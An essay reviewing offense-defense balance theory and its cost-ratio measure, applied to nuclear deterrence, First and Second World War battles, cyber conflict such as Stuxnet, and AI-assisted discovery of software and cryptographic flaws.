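In a conventional war, an attacker takes territory by beating the forces that hold it. But a country with nuclear weapons can lose its army and still destroy the victor's cities. To conquer it without unacceptable losses, the attacker has to remove its ability to retaliate by destroying its missiles before launch, shooting down the ones that survive, or both. Y is then the cost of removing that ability, and X is the cost of the retaliatory force. Most offense-defense theorists think nuclear weapons have moved the balance heavily toward defense, because a force that can survive a first strike makes the losses from conquest far too high.

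Glaser and Kaufmann's definition implies that missile defense can count as spending on offense. A missile shield over the attacker's cities helps remove the victim's ability to retaliate, so its cost belongs in Y, regardless of why the government built it. Lynn-Jones notes that scholars still disagree about whether national missile defenses are offensive in effect.

This inference reverses the meaning of McNamara's 1966 estimates. In the case least favorable to Nike-X, the United States had to spend $4 for every $1 of the Soviet response, which fails Nitze's test badly. But with the American shield counted as offense and the Soviet missiles as the means of preventing conquest, the same 4 to 1 favors defense, because the Soviet deterrent is cheap to preserve. (The figures cover only one program and the response to it, so 4 is not an estimate of Y/X for the two countries' whole forces.)

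Soviet officials argued along these lines in 1985, insisting that they would have to build up their intercontinental missiles if the Strategic Defense Initiative went ahead. Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam recorded their position in a personal note a week after Nitze's speech, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech reproduces it. The Soviets were bargaining in arms talks and may have exaggerated their alarm, but one would expect this position from a government that saw the initiative as a threat to its deterrent.

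How to count the cost of missile defense depends on what it protects. Interceptors around a country's own missile silos help its retaliatory force survive a first strike, so their cost belongs in X.

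## Estimating the ratio, and the main objections

The defender's forces already exist and have a price, but the attacking force in Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is usually hypothetical. They propose to estimate the force the attacker would need by net assessment, which means modeling how one side's forces would fare against the other's in a specified mission. The analyst fixes the defender's forces and the attacker's goal, then models the fighting. If the attacker loses, the analyst keeps enlarging the attacking force and rerunning the model until the attacker wins. The analyst then prices both forces.

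Defense analysts already do much of this work. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen judged that a Warsaw Pact attack on NATO in central Europe would probably fail if the Pact had a 1.2 to 1 advantage in forces. The Pact therefore probably needed a larger advantage, but this result doesn't show whether 1.5 to 1 would have been enough or whether it needed 3 to 1. To find out, an analyst has to repeat the assessment with larger Pact forces until the attack would probably succeed.

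### Turning forces into money

To convert a force ratio into a cost ratio, the analyst must price both sides' forces. If a unit of Pact forces cost as much as the equivalent NATO unit, Posen's result would put Y/X above 1.2, and defense would have the advantage. If Pact units cost half as much, the lower limit would be 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the balance could favor either side.

Soldiers are hard to price because some armies draft them and others hire them. Suppose an attacker needs $10 billion of equipment and 500,000 troops for a year. Conscripts paid $2,000 each add $1 billion, while volunteers paid $20,000 each add $10 billion. Against a defender that has spent $10 billion, the balance is 1.1 with conscripts and 2 with volunteers, even if the two armies would fight equally well. The lower ratio reflects what the attacker's treasury pays, but the higher one is closer to what the country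 gives up, because a drafted mechanic no longer repairs tractors. The higher ratio therefore seems better for comparisons with the size of the two economies. The CIA ran into a related problem in the 1970s when it estimated what Soviet forces would cost at American prices, because each pay raise for American volunteers made the Soviet army look more expensive.

A model that enlarges an existing army may also miss the cheapest army that would win. The Pact might have done better with more artillery and fewer tanks, in which case the model overstates Y. NATO might have got more protection for the same money by deploying its forces differently, in which case the ratio understates how strong the defense could be.

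Lynn-Jones's imagined desert exercise avoids some of these problems, because both commanders buy at the same prices and choose their own forces, and the attackers' budget rises until they win often enough. The ratio still depends on how often they must win. If the defenders have $100 million, and the attackers win 70 percent of the time with $220 million and 90 percent of the time with $300 million, the balance could be 2.2 or 3. Lynn-Jones accepts that the standard is arbitrary, but compares it to the consumer price index, which prices a basket of goods that most people don't regularly buy and still gives some idea of whether prices are rising. If the Army keeps the 70 percent threshold and the balance goes from 2.2 to 2.6, that year's new technology has helped the defense.

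Lynn-Jones leaves nuclear weapons out of the ratio because they might make the defender unbeatable however much the attacker spends. The balance would be difficult to calculate for past eras, and the calculation could not show what leaders at the time believed about it. He therefore thinks the ratio could at best explain broad patterns, and would be less useful for explaining why a particular government went to war.

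### How exact does the estimate have to be?

The strategist Colin Gray doubted that anyone can know the costs of a war in advance. If he is right, Y is unknowable, however good the model. The reply is that rough or relative estimates are often enough.

Suppose an attacker is twice as rich as the defender, and analysts can only place the balance between 3 and 6. Dividing 2 by each figure gives 0.67 and 0.33, so the attacker can't afford to win anywhere in that range, and the defender doesn't need a better estimate. A narrower range of 1.5 to 3 would be much less useful, because the results would be 1.33 and 0.67, and the defender wouldn't know whether it was safe.

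Estimating how a change would shift the balance is often easier than estimating the balance itself. A new minefield along a likely invasion route raises the attacker's costs whether the balance was 2 or 4 before, so a government can compare a minefield with another tank battalion without knowing the balance. Gray's doubt is strongest when the two sides are close, which is also when a government most wants an answer.

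### The Somme in 1916 and 1918

Stacie Goddard criticized the optimality assumption, that both sides make the best choices open to them, in a letter in *Correspondence* (1998). Her example is two offensives on the same part of the Western Front. Glaser and Kaufmann replied to their critics in the same exchange.

On the Somme in 1916, the British and French advanced about six miles in four and a half months. In Operation Michael, which began in March 1918, the Germans attacked over much of the same ground with similar weapons. They advanced up to 40 miles by early April and captured more than 75,000 British soldiers, according to the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat. Paier, in *The German Offensives, 1918*, attributes the initial success mainly to infiltration tactics. Small groups of infantry bypassed strongpoints and pushed into the rear, leaving the troops who followed to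 deal with any remaining resistance.

Goddard argues that the best strategy is known only afterward. An analyst in 1916 who tried to assume optimal play would have used the best methods known at the time and greatly overestimated what it took to break a trench line. If the estimate can be corrected only after someone has invented and tried a better attack, the correction comes too late for the government that needed it.

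One way to answer her is to use Glaser and Kaufmann's definition, which treats skill as separate from the balance. The Germans' better tactics then count as a gain in German skill, and the balance need not have changed between 1916 and 1918. This keeps the concept coherent, but it would not have helped anyone measure the balance in 1916. A more practical answer is to assume the best methods known at the time and treat the estimate as provisional, since it can still be badly wrong when one side finds a new method.

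The contrast between the two battles is also weaker than it first appears. Besides the change in tactics, Russia's exit from the war had let Germany move divisions west, and Germany put 74 divisions into the attack. Michael still fell short of strategic success, because the British and French moved reserves by rail to stop it. In Paier's account, broken terrain and the lack of a goal after the breakthrough also contributed, and the British were getting used to the new tactics by the second German offensive. Optimality applies to both sides, so the analyst has to consider how the attack would fare against defenders who had also adapted. The ratio defines success as winning the war, and by that standard Germany's force in 1918 was still too small. Goddard's example shows that tactics can greatly change the cost of a breakthrough, but it is weaker evidence about the cost of conquest.

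### Force employment

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist who studies land warfare, argues in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* (2001) that the balance depends mainly on the strategic and tactical choices armies make, whereas orthodox theory emphasizes technology. He calls these choices force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics armies use in battle. He tested the two theories against each other and found that his own performed better. A 2005 review of his book *Military Power* describes him as giving force employment as big a role in deciding land wars as the size of the forces and the sophistication of their technology.

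Modern firepower is deadly to troops who bunch together in the open. Attackers can survive it by spreading out, using cover and moving in small groups while their artillery suppresses the defenders. Defenders can do so by arranging their positions in depth and holding reserves well back. An army that has mastered these methods loses far fewer people to the same weapons than one that hasn't.

Two of the battles Biddle studies in the book ended the opposite way from what a theory based only on the weapons of the period would have predicted. In Operation Michael, German infantry broke through in the age of machine guns and trenches, when defense supposedly had the advantage. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, three British armored divisions attacked German positions in Normandy after a huge air bombardment. Tanks and aircraft supposedly favored offense by then, but the deep German defenses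 stopped the attack after a few miles.

Blagden notes that Biddle is among the scholars who prefer to count casualties and ground taken. Biddle's theory changes what the analyst has to hold constant when estimating the ratio, but it doesn't refute the ratio. Suppose a defender has spent $10 billion and put nearly all its troops in the front line. An attacker would need $12 billion to win, but would need $30 billion against a well-organized defense in depth. The balance is 1.2 if the analyst uses the actual deployment and 3 if the analyst assumes the best one.

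The defender needs the 1.2 to judge what could happen this year, and the 3 to see that it can make conquest $18 billion more expensive by retraining and moving its army, probably for much less than new weapons would cost. An analyst who reported only the 3, because it is the optimal ratio, would leave the government dangerously confident. If Biddle is right about how much force employment matters, gaps this large may be common, and the optimal ratio will then be a poor guide to how the next war would go.

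### Technology and decisions for war

Keir Lieber criticizes the theory that uses the ratio. In *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), he examined four major developments since 1850 to see whether they had shifted the balance as theorists expected, and whether the shift had made war more or less likely. He later expanded the argument into a book, *War and the Engineers*. Pavelec notes in a 2009 review of the book that Lieber considers military and political outcomes separately, so a technology could favor one side in battle without affecting whether governments went to war.

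| Technology | Predicted advantage | Reason for the prediction | Political test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Offense | Armies mobilize and move faster | Prussia's wars of 1864–1871 |
| Artillery and small arms | Defense | Attackers have to cross ground under heavier fire | Germany in 1914 |
| Tanks | Offense | Armies can break through trench lines | Germany in 1939 |
| Nuclear weapons | Defense | A conqueror risks destruction in return | The Cold War |

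Lieber found that the rule linking mobility to offense and firepower to defense doesn't hold up well for battle outcomes. Both sides need mobility, attackers to exploit a breakthrough and defenders to reinforce the threatened point, as the British and French did by train in 1918. Both also need firepower, defenders to slow an advance and attackers to break into a position before help arrives. Lieber allows that technology can occasionally favor one side. In his review of *War and the Engineers*, Damon Coletta writes that across the cases, new mobility could serve defensive as well as offensive goals, and armies or governments could find ways around new firepower.

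Lieber's findings about decisions for war are more damaging to the theory. He concludes that "perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war." In Blagden's summary of the Prussian and German cases, leaders attacked because they thought they could improve their country's position by defeating its rivals, and they used whatever technology they had. They often expected heavy costs and a real risk of failure. Jervis, by contrast, attributes much of the harm in 1914 to a mistaken belief in the offense. Lieber calls his alternative technological opportunism. Even fortifications can help an aggressor, because they free troops to attack somewhere else.

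Lynn-Jones concedes that the evidence is mixed even for nuclear weapons, which should be the theory's best case. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but their vigorous arms race seems unnecessary if both were so hard to conquer. Fearon's study of European wars since 1648 is also a problem for the theory, since he found that war was apparently less frequent when offense was stronger.

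Lieber tested the version of the theory in which technology alone sets the balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio also counts geography, force size, nationalism and captured resources. If technology favored neither side, a German attack across the Channel would still cost far more than one across the French border. Lieber's battle findings therefore remove one source of variation and leave the ratio otherwise intact. They might even make the ratio easier to estimate, since mountains and seas are easier to assess than a new weapon.

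His findings about decisions apply more broadly, because leaders who attack despite expecting heavy losses may do so whether those losses come from machine guns or from mountains. But a defensive advantage isn't supposed to stop every attack. Under the cost ratio, an attacker four times as rich as its victim can afford to win at a balance of 3. Showing that the balance doesn't matter would require comparing states with similar ambitions and resources but different balances, and Lieber's four cases allow little of that.

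Lieber separates equipment from doctrine partly on the grounds that powerful militaries quickly learn to make the best use of what they have. Coletta challenges this with research on Germany between the world wars, which describes years of reorganization and experiment before the army had worked out how to use its tanks. Lieber's assumption is close to Glaser and Kaufmann's, so Goddard's objection applies to him as well. If armies take years to discover what a weapon can do, a test of the equipment alone may miss the weapon's effect.

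### Attacks that had to wait

In defending the balance, Blagden concedes to Lieber that the motives for war come from politics, and that a state can't reliably prove its peaceful intentions by adopting a defensive posture. But a government that wants to attack still has to decide whether it can succeed at an acceptable cost, and he thinks the balance matters to that decision. In his view, the balance affects whether rivalry turns into war, even though it doesn't cause the rivalry.

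Blagden points out that studies of wars are biased because they include only cases in which at least one side thought attacking was worth the risk. They omit the attacks that governments rejected as too difficult. Lieber's Prussian and German cases have this problem. Blagden's partial solution is to study attacks that leaders postponed.

Germany defeated the British army in France in 1940 but couldn't follow it across the Channel. The Allies first agreed to invade western Europe in 1942, then considered 1943, and landed in 1944 after assembling an overwhelming force. Blagden attributes the effect of water partly to cost, since money that would buy rifles for two soldiers on land might buy a rifle and a boat for only one marine. In that example, each soldier who reaches the enemy costs the attacker twice as much before any fighting starts, so Y rises even though the defender spends nothing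 more.

The German invasion of the Soviet Union is a clearer test. Germany postponed it from mid-May to late June 1941, which Blagden attributes largely to spring rains that had left the ground too wet for tracked vehicles. The two countries' resources hardly changed in those weeks, so the balance of power doesn't easily explain the delay.

These cases are good evidence that the difficulty of attacking affects when and where leaders attack. They are weaker evidence that it prevents wars, since all three delays happened after war had begun, and two of the three attacks eventually went ahead. Blagden acknowledges that his examples are subject to the selection problem.

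Unlike Glaser and Kaufmann, he also counts the knowledge and skill of the people using the weapons as part of technology. He thinks separating skill from technology is tidy but meaningless. An analyst who followed him would price the force needed to beat the defender's army as it would actually fight, which gives 1.2 instead of 3 in the earlier example.

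## Cost comparisons in cyber conflict and AI

Glaser and Kaufmann assume an attacker who wants territory. A cyberattacker usually wants to copy files, shut down a service or damage machinery, and each of those has a different cost. An attack can also partly succeed, as when an intruder gets half of a database. Networks are also man-made, and Huntley and Shives point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace* that the people who run them can redesign them, for instance by keeping data and instructions in physically separate memory, which would rule out some kinds of malware.

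Some analysts nevertheless applied the cost question to cyber conflict almost unchanged. Huntley and Shives cite Martin Libicki, who judged around 2009 that offsetting an additional dollar of cyber offense took far more than a dollar of defense. Like Nitze's test, this claim is about marginal cost. Libicki pointed to US government spending on military network security, but a large defense budget may only mean that there is a lot to protect.

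### The value of the goal

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton defines the balance for a particular pair of adversaries using value as well as cost. For each side, she subtracts the cost of the operation from its value to that side, then compares the two results.

Suppose a company spends $1 million protecting its designs, and a thief would have to spend $2 million to get past the protection. The cost ratio is 2, which favors defense. If the designs are worth $50 million to the thief, stealing them would still net $48 million, but if they are worth only $1.5 million, the thief would lose $500,000. The company therefore can't tell from the cost ratio alone whether to expect a theft.

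As with Fearon's measure, the drawback is that someone has to put a numerical value on what leaders want. This is manageable for commercial designs but much harder for a nuclear program.

Slayton also treats organizational skill as central, whereas Glaser and Kaufmann exclude skill from the balance. Her policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), describes attackers and defenders racing to find the same randomly scattered flaws. The more complex the system, the more flaws it has, and the less likely the defenders are to find every one first. But a well-run organization can check software for common errors before release, scan for flaws continually and install updates promptly. It also has full access to its own system, while the attacker has only a few ways in. Slayton thinks most failures of cyber defense so far have come from poor management, and that attackers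 have done well largely because their goals were simple.

Her reason for including skill seems sound for cyber conflict, where most of the money goes to skilled people. A better team does the same job in fewer hours, so an analyst can hardly estimate the cost without judging how skilled the team is.

### What Stuxnet cost

Stuxnet was a computer worm that the United States and Israel built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton puts the attackers' costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's defensive costs in the tens of millions. She stresses that these are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The attackers probably spent more, but it is unclear how much more. Read literally, the estimates allow any ratio of the attackers' costs to Iran's from about 1 ($100 million against $100 million) to nearly 100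 (almost $1 billion against $10 million).

Gathering intelligence was the biggest expense. To damage centrifuges unnoticed, the attackers had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure inside the machines. Engineers pass much of that knowledge to one another without writing it down, so the attackers needed human spies as well as hackers.

Huntley and Shives (2025), in *Strategic Impacts of the Cyber Offense/Defense Balance*, contrast Slayton's work with a 2012 calculation in which defense cost about seven times as much as offense in one case study, also of Stuxnet. The attackers' costs came to less than $5 million, covering a ten-person team for four years, some computing equipment, one test centrifuge and a markup for secrecy. Iran's costs were about $34 million because they included security for its entire nuclear program. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which costs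 to count. Slayton's treatment of the attack seems more realistic, because a team of programmers could not have built the worm without the intelligence.

Neither figure is exactly Y/X, because that ratio uses the cost of the cheapest attack that would succeed. The United States and Israel may have spent more than they needed to, and Slayton judges that they set Iran back by less than three months.

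Slayton estimates that both sides valued the nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, so she doubts that costs were either side's main concern. If the attack cost $300 million and the defense $30 million, the attackers spent ten times as much as the defenders, but each side spent at most 3 percent of the program's value for a year. Using a full year's value somewhat favors the attackers, since they delayed the program briefly rather than ending it. But even three months of the program would be worth $2.5 billion, several times the cost of the attack.

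Valeriano (2017) objects in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* that Stuxnet is probably an outlier because it was an enormous operation against an isolated plant with rather cheap security. Slayton answers that she chose it because it was influential, and that many governments would like to cause physical damage through computers. Both can be right, because Stuxnet is good evidence against the claim that offense is cheap everywhere in cyberspace but poor evidence about ordinary data theft, which Slayton agrees is much easier.

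Better data will be hard to get. Valeriano suggests using wargames to collect it, but when Slayton asked an organizer of a National Security Agency exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took, the organizer said they didn't record that. Real intruders seldom reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost.

### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens to the balance when attacker and defender both spend more. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. The defender here is everyone with an interest in fixing the software.

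Suppose a system has 10 flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them on average. An attacker who spends A units finds A flaws. A defender who spends D units finds D of the 10, independently of the attacker, so any flaw the attacker has found has a (10 − D)/10 chance of being one the defender missed. For efforts up to 10 units,

expected zero-days = A × (10 − D)/10

To expect one zero-day, the attacker therefore needs A = 10/(10 − D). Dividing that by D gives a cost ratio with the attacker on top, as in Y/X. (Garfinkel and Dafoe put the defender on top, so their ratio rises when attacking gets easier.)

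| Defender's effort | Zero-days if the attacker spends the same | Attacker's effort for one zero-day | Attacker ÷ defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0 | No amount is enough | None |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, because the two are unlikely to find the same flaws. Past the halfway point, more effort helps the defender, who has fewer and fewer flaws left to find. The defender's ninth unit of effort doubles the effort the attacker needs, from 5 units to 10.

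Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion, which extends Glaser and Kaufmann's point about force size. On a front with 10 points, for example, attackers might need twice the defenders' strength to break through at any point, and neither side might benefit from placing more than one unit at a point. The defenders spread out evenly, while the attackers concentrate. If each side has 1 unit, 0.8 of an attacking unit gets through. That amount rises to 1.2 units with 2 on each side, falls back to 0.8 with 4, and reaches zero with 5. Larger armies favor defense only once they are large enough to start filling the gaps along the front.

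Missile defense probably works differently. If each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of stopping its missile, about 5 of 10 missiles get past 10 interceptors and about 50 of 100 get past 100, so the damage grows even though the share that gets through stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

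The zero-day model leaves out two problems for defenders. It treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but users are often slow to install the fix. It also assumes that no new flaws appear, so a company that keeps adding code may never reach the bottom row of the table.

### Can a stronger offense leave states better off?

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that states' welfare first falls and then rises as attacking gets easier. Offense-defense theorists have generally assumed that it keeps falling. The paper defines the balance by the attacker's chance of winning with given forces, rather than by cost.

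The simplest version of their model has two identical states, each with resources worth 1 a year. In peace, each pays for arms and gets half of whatever is in dispute. In war, the loser disappears and gets nothing more, while the winner takes everything and never has to arm again. For illustration, let arms cost 0.2 a year, the disputed issues be worth 0.4, the rival's territory 0.5 and the cost of war 0.3, and let each year count for 90 percent of the one before. Peace is then worth 1 a year to each state, or 10 in total. An attack that wins with probability p is worth 0.8 + 14.5p, so attacking is better than peace only if p is above about 0.63. Higher arms spending makes peace less valuable and lowers this threshold. If each state has to spend 0.4 on arms, peace is worth only 8, and attacking is better once p is above about 0.51.

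In the fuller versions, the states choose how much to arm. As offense grows stronger from a very weak position, they have to spend more to deter each other, so welfare falls even though peace holds. Eventually war becomes the only outcome. Beyond that point, a stronger offense raises welfare because wars end in fewer operations and the states arm less, since striking first matters more than having a slightly bigger army. Welfare is lowest in the middle of the range, where arms spending is heavy and wars are long, and it is still highest when defense is very strong.

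Bressler and colleagues cite Japan's century of civil war before 1600, which ended when warlords became able to conquer and hold large areas. They also urge caution, because leaders have often expected quick victories and instead fought wars of attrition that lasted years.

The rise in welfare depends on strong assumptions: the two states are equally powerful, face the same balance and have no allies, and the winner's gains last forever. Welfare here means a state's expected payoff before anyone knows who will win, so a rise doesn't mean that the losing state benefits. The result also gives no reason to welcome easier cyberattacks, because the benefit comes from conquest ending the rivalry. After a data theft, both states still exist and keep paying for defenses.

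### Who uses AI well?

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better automated tools for finding flaws as extra effort on both sides. In the 10-flaw example, suppose each side starts with 2 units of effort and AI tools make that effort four times as productive. If both sides adopt the tools, the expected number of zero-days stays at 1.6. It rises to 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 if only the attacker adopts them and falls to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 if only the defender does. The result in this example depends far more on who adopts the tools than on how good they are.

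Two analyses from 2025 predict that attackers will have the advantage, at least for a time. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) models an attack using the target's value, the costs of attacking and defending it, and a chance of success that depends on both costs. If a $1 million target costs $150,000 to attack and the attack has a 10% chance of success, the attacker expects to lose $50,000. If automation cuts the cost of the attack to $20,000, the attacker expects to gain $80,000, even though the defense is no worse than before. The paper predicts that AI will eventually strengthen defense too, but more slowly.

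*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) looks at organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses, unlike large technology companies, some of which already invest in AI-driven defenses. Citing Glaser and Kaufmann, it defines the offense-defense balance as the relative investment each side needs to win. It also draws on research showing that attackers pick targets where a break-in is likely to be profitable.

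| Analysis | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost | Goal | Do both sides use AI well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel and Dafoe | Effort spent finding flaws | Effort spent finding flaws | A flaw the defender missed | Yes, in the basic case |
| *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* | Attacking one target | Protecting that target | A target of given value | Attackers benefit sooner |
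| *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* | Investment needed to win | Investment needed to win | A profitable break-in | No, the defenders lag |

The two 2025 papers drop the assumption that defenders act optimally, much as an analyst who followed Biddle would estimate the cost of attacking an army as it is actually deployed. That is the right choice for a hospital assessing this year's threats. It is less useful for predicting where the balance will settle, because the gap closes if the hospital buys the same tools as attackers or its software supplier finds the flaws first. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that different automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders.

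*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examines whether AI shifts the balance toward attackers or defenders, without judging which side is ahead. As with the minefield, the direction of a change can be easier to judge than the level. But even the direction is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such shifts sometimes unpredictable, since a tool that detects flaws for defenders may also help attackers exploit them.

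### A $100,000 discovery

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used its AI model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The model's work cost about $100,000. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and Anthropic says the finding affects no system in current use.

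The $100,000 covers only part of an attacker's costs, so it should not be used alone as the numerator of a cost ratio. An attacker would also need a target that used HAWK and a way to profit from the flaw. Checking a result also costs money. Anthropic published two results that day, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that one of them was correct. If only one search in four found a flaw this serious, the average cost per discovery would be $400,000.

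There is no matching figure for the denominator. It could be what HAWK's designers and reviewers had spent on checking the scheme, or the cost of replacing HAWK in every device that used it. The replacement cost was close to zero because no one had deployed HAWK. The designers withdrew the scheme, and Wetmore (2026), writing for the security company Entrust in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, counts this as a success for the process that vets new standards.

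In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the $100,000 counts toward the defender's effort because Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw. A spy agency could have spent the same amount, kept the flaw secret and waited for HAWK to become a standard.
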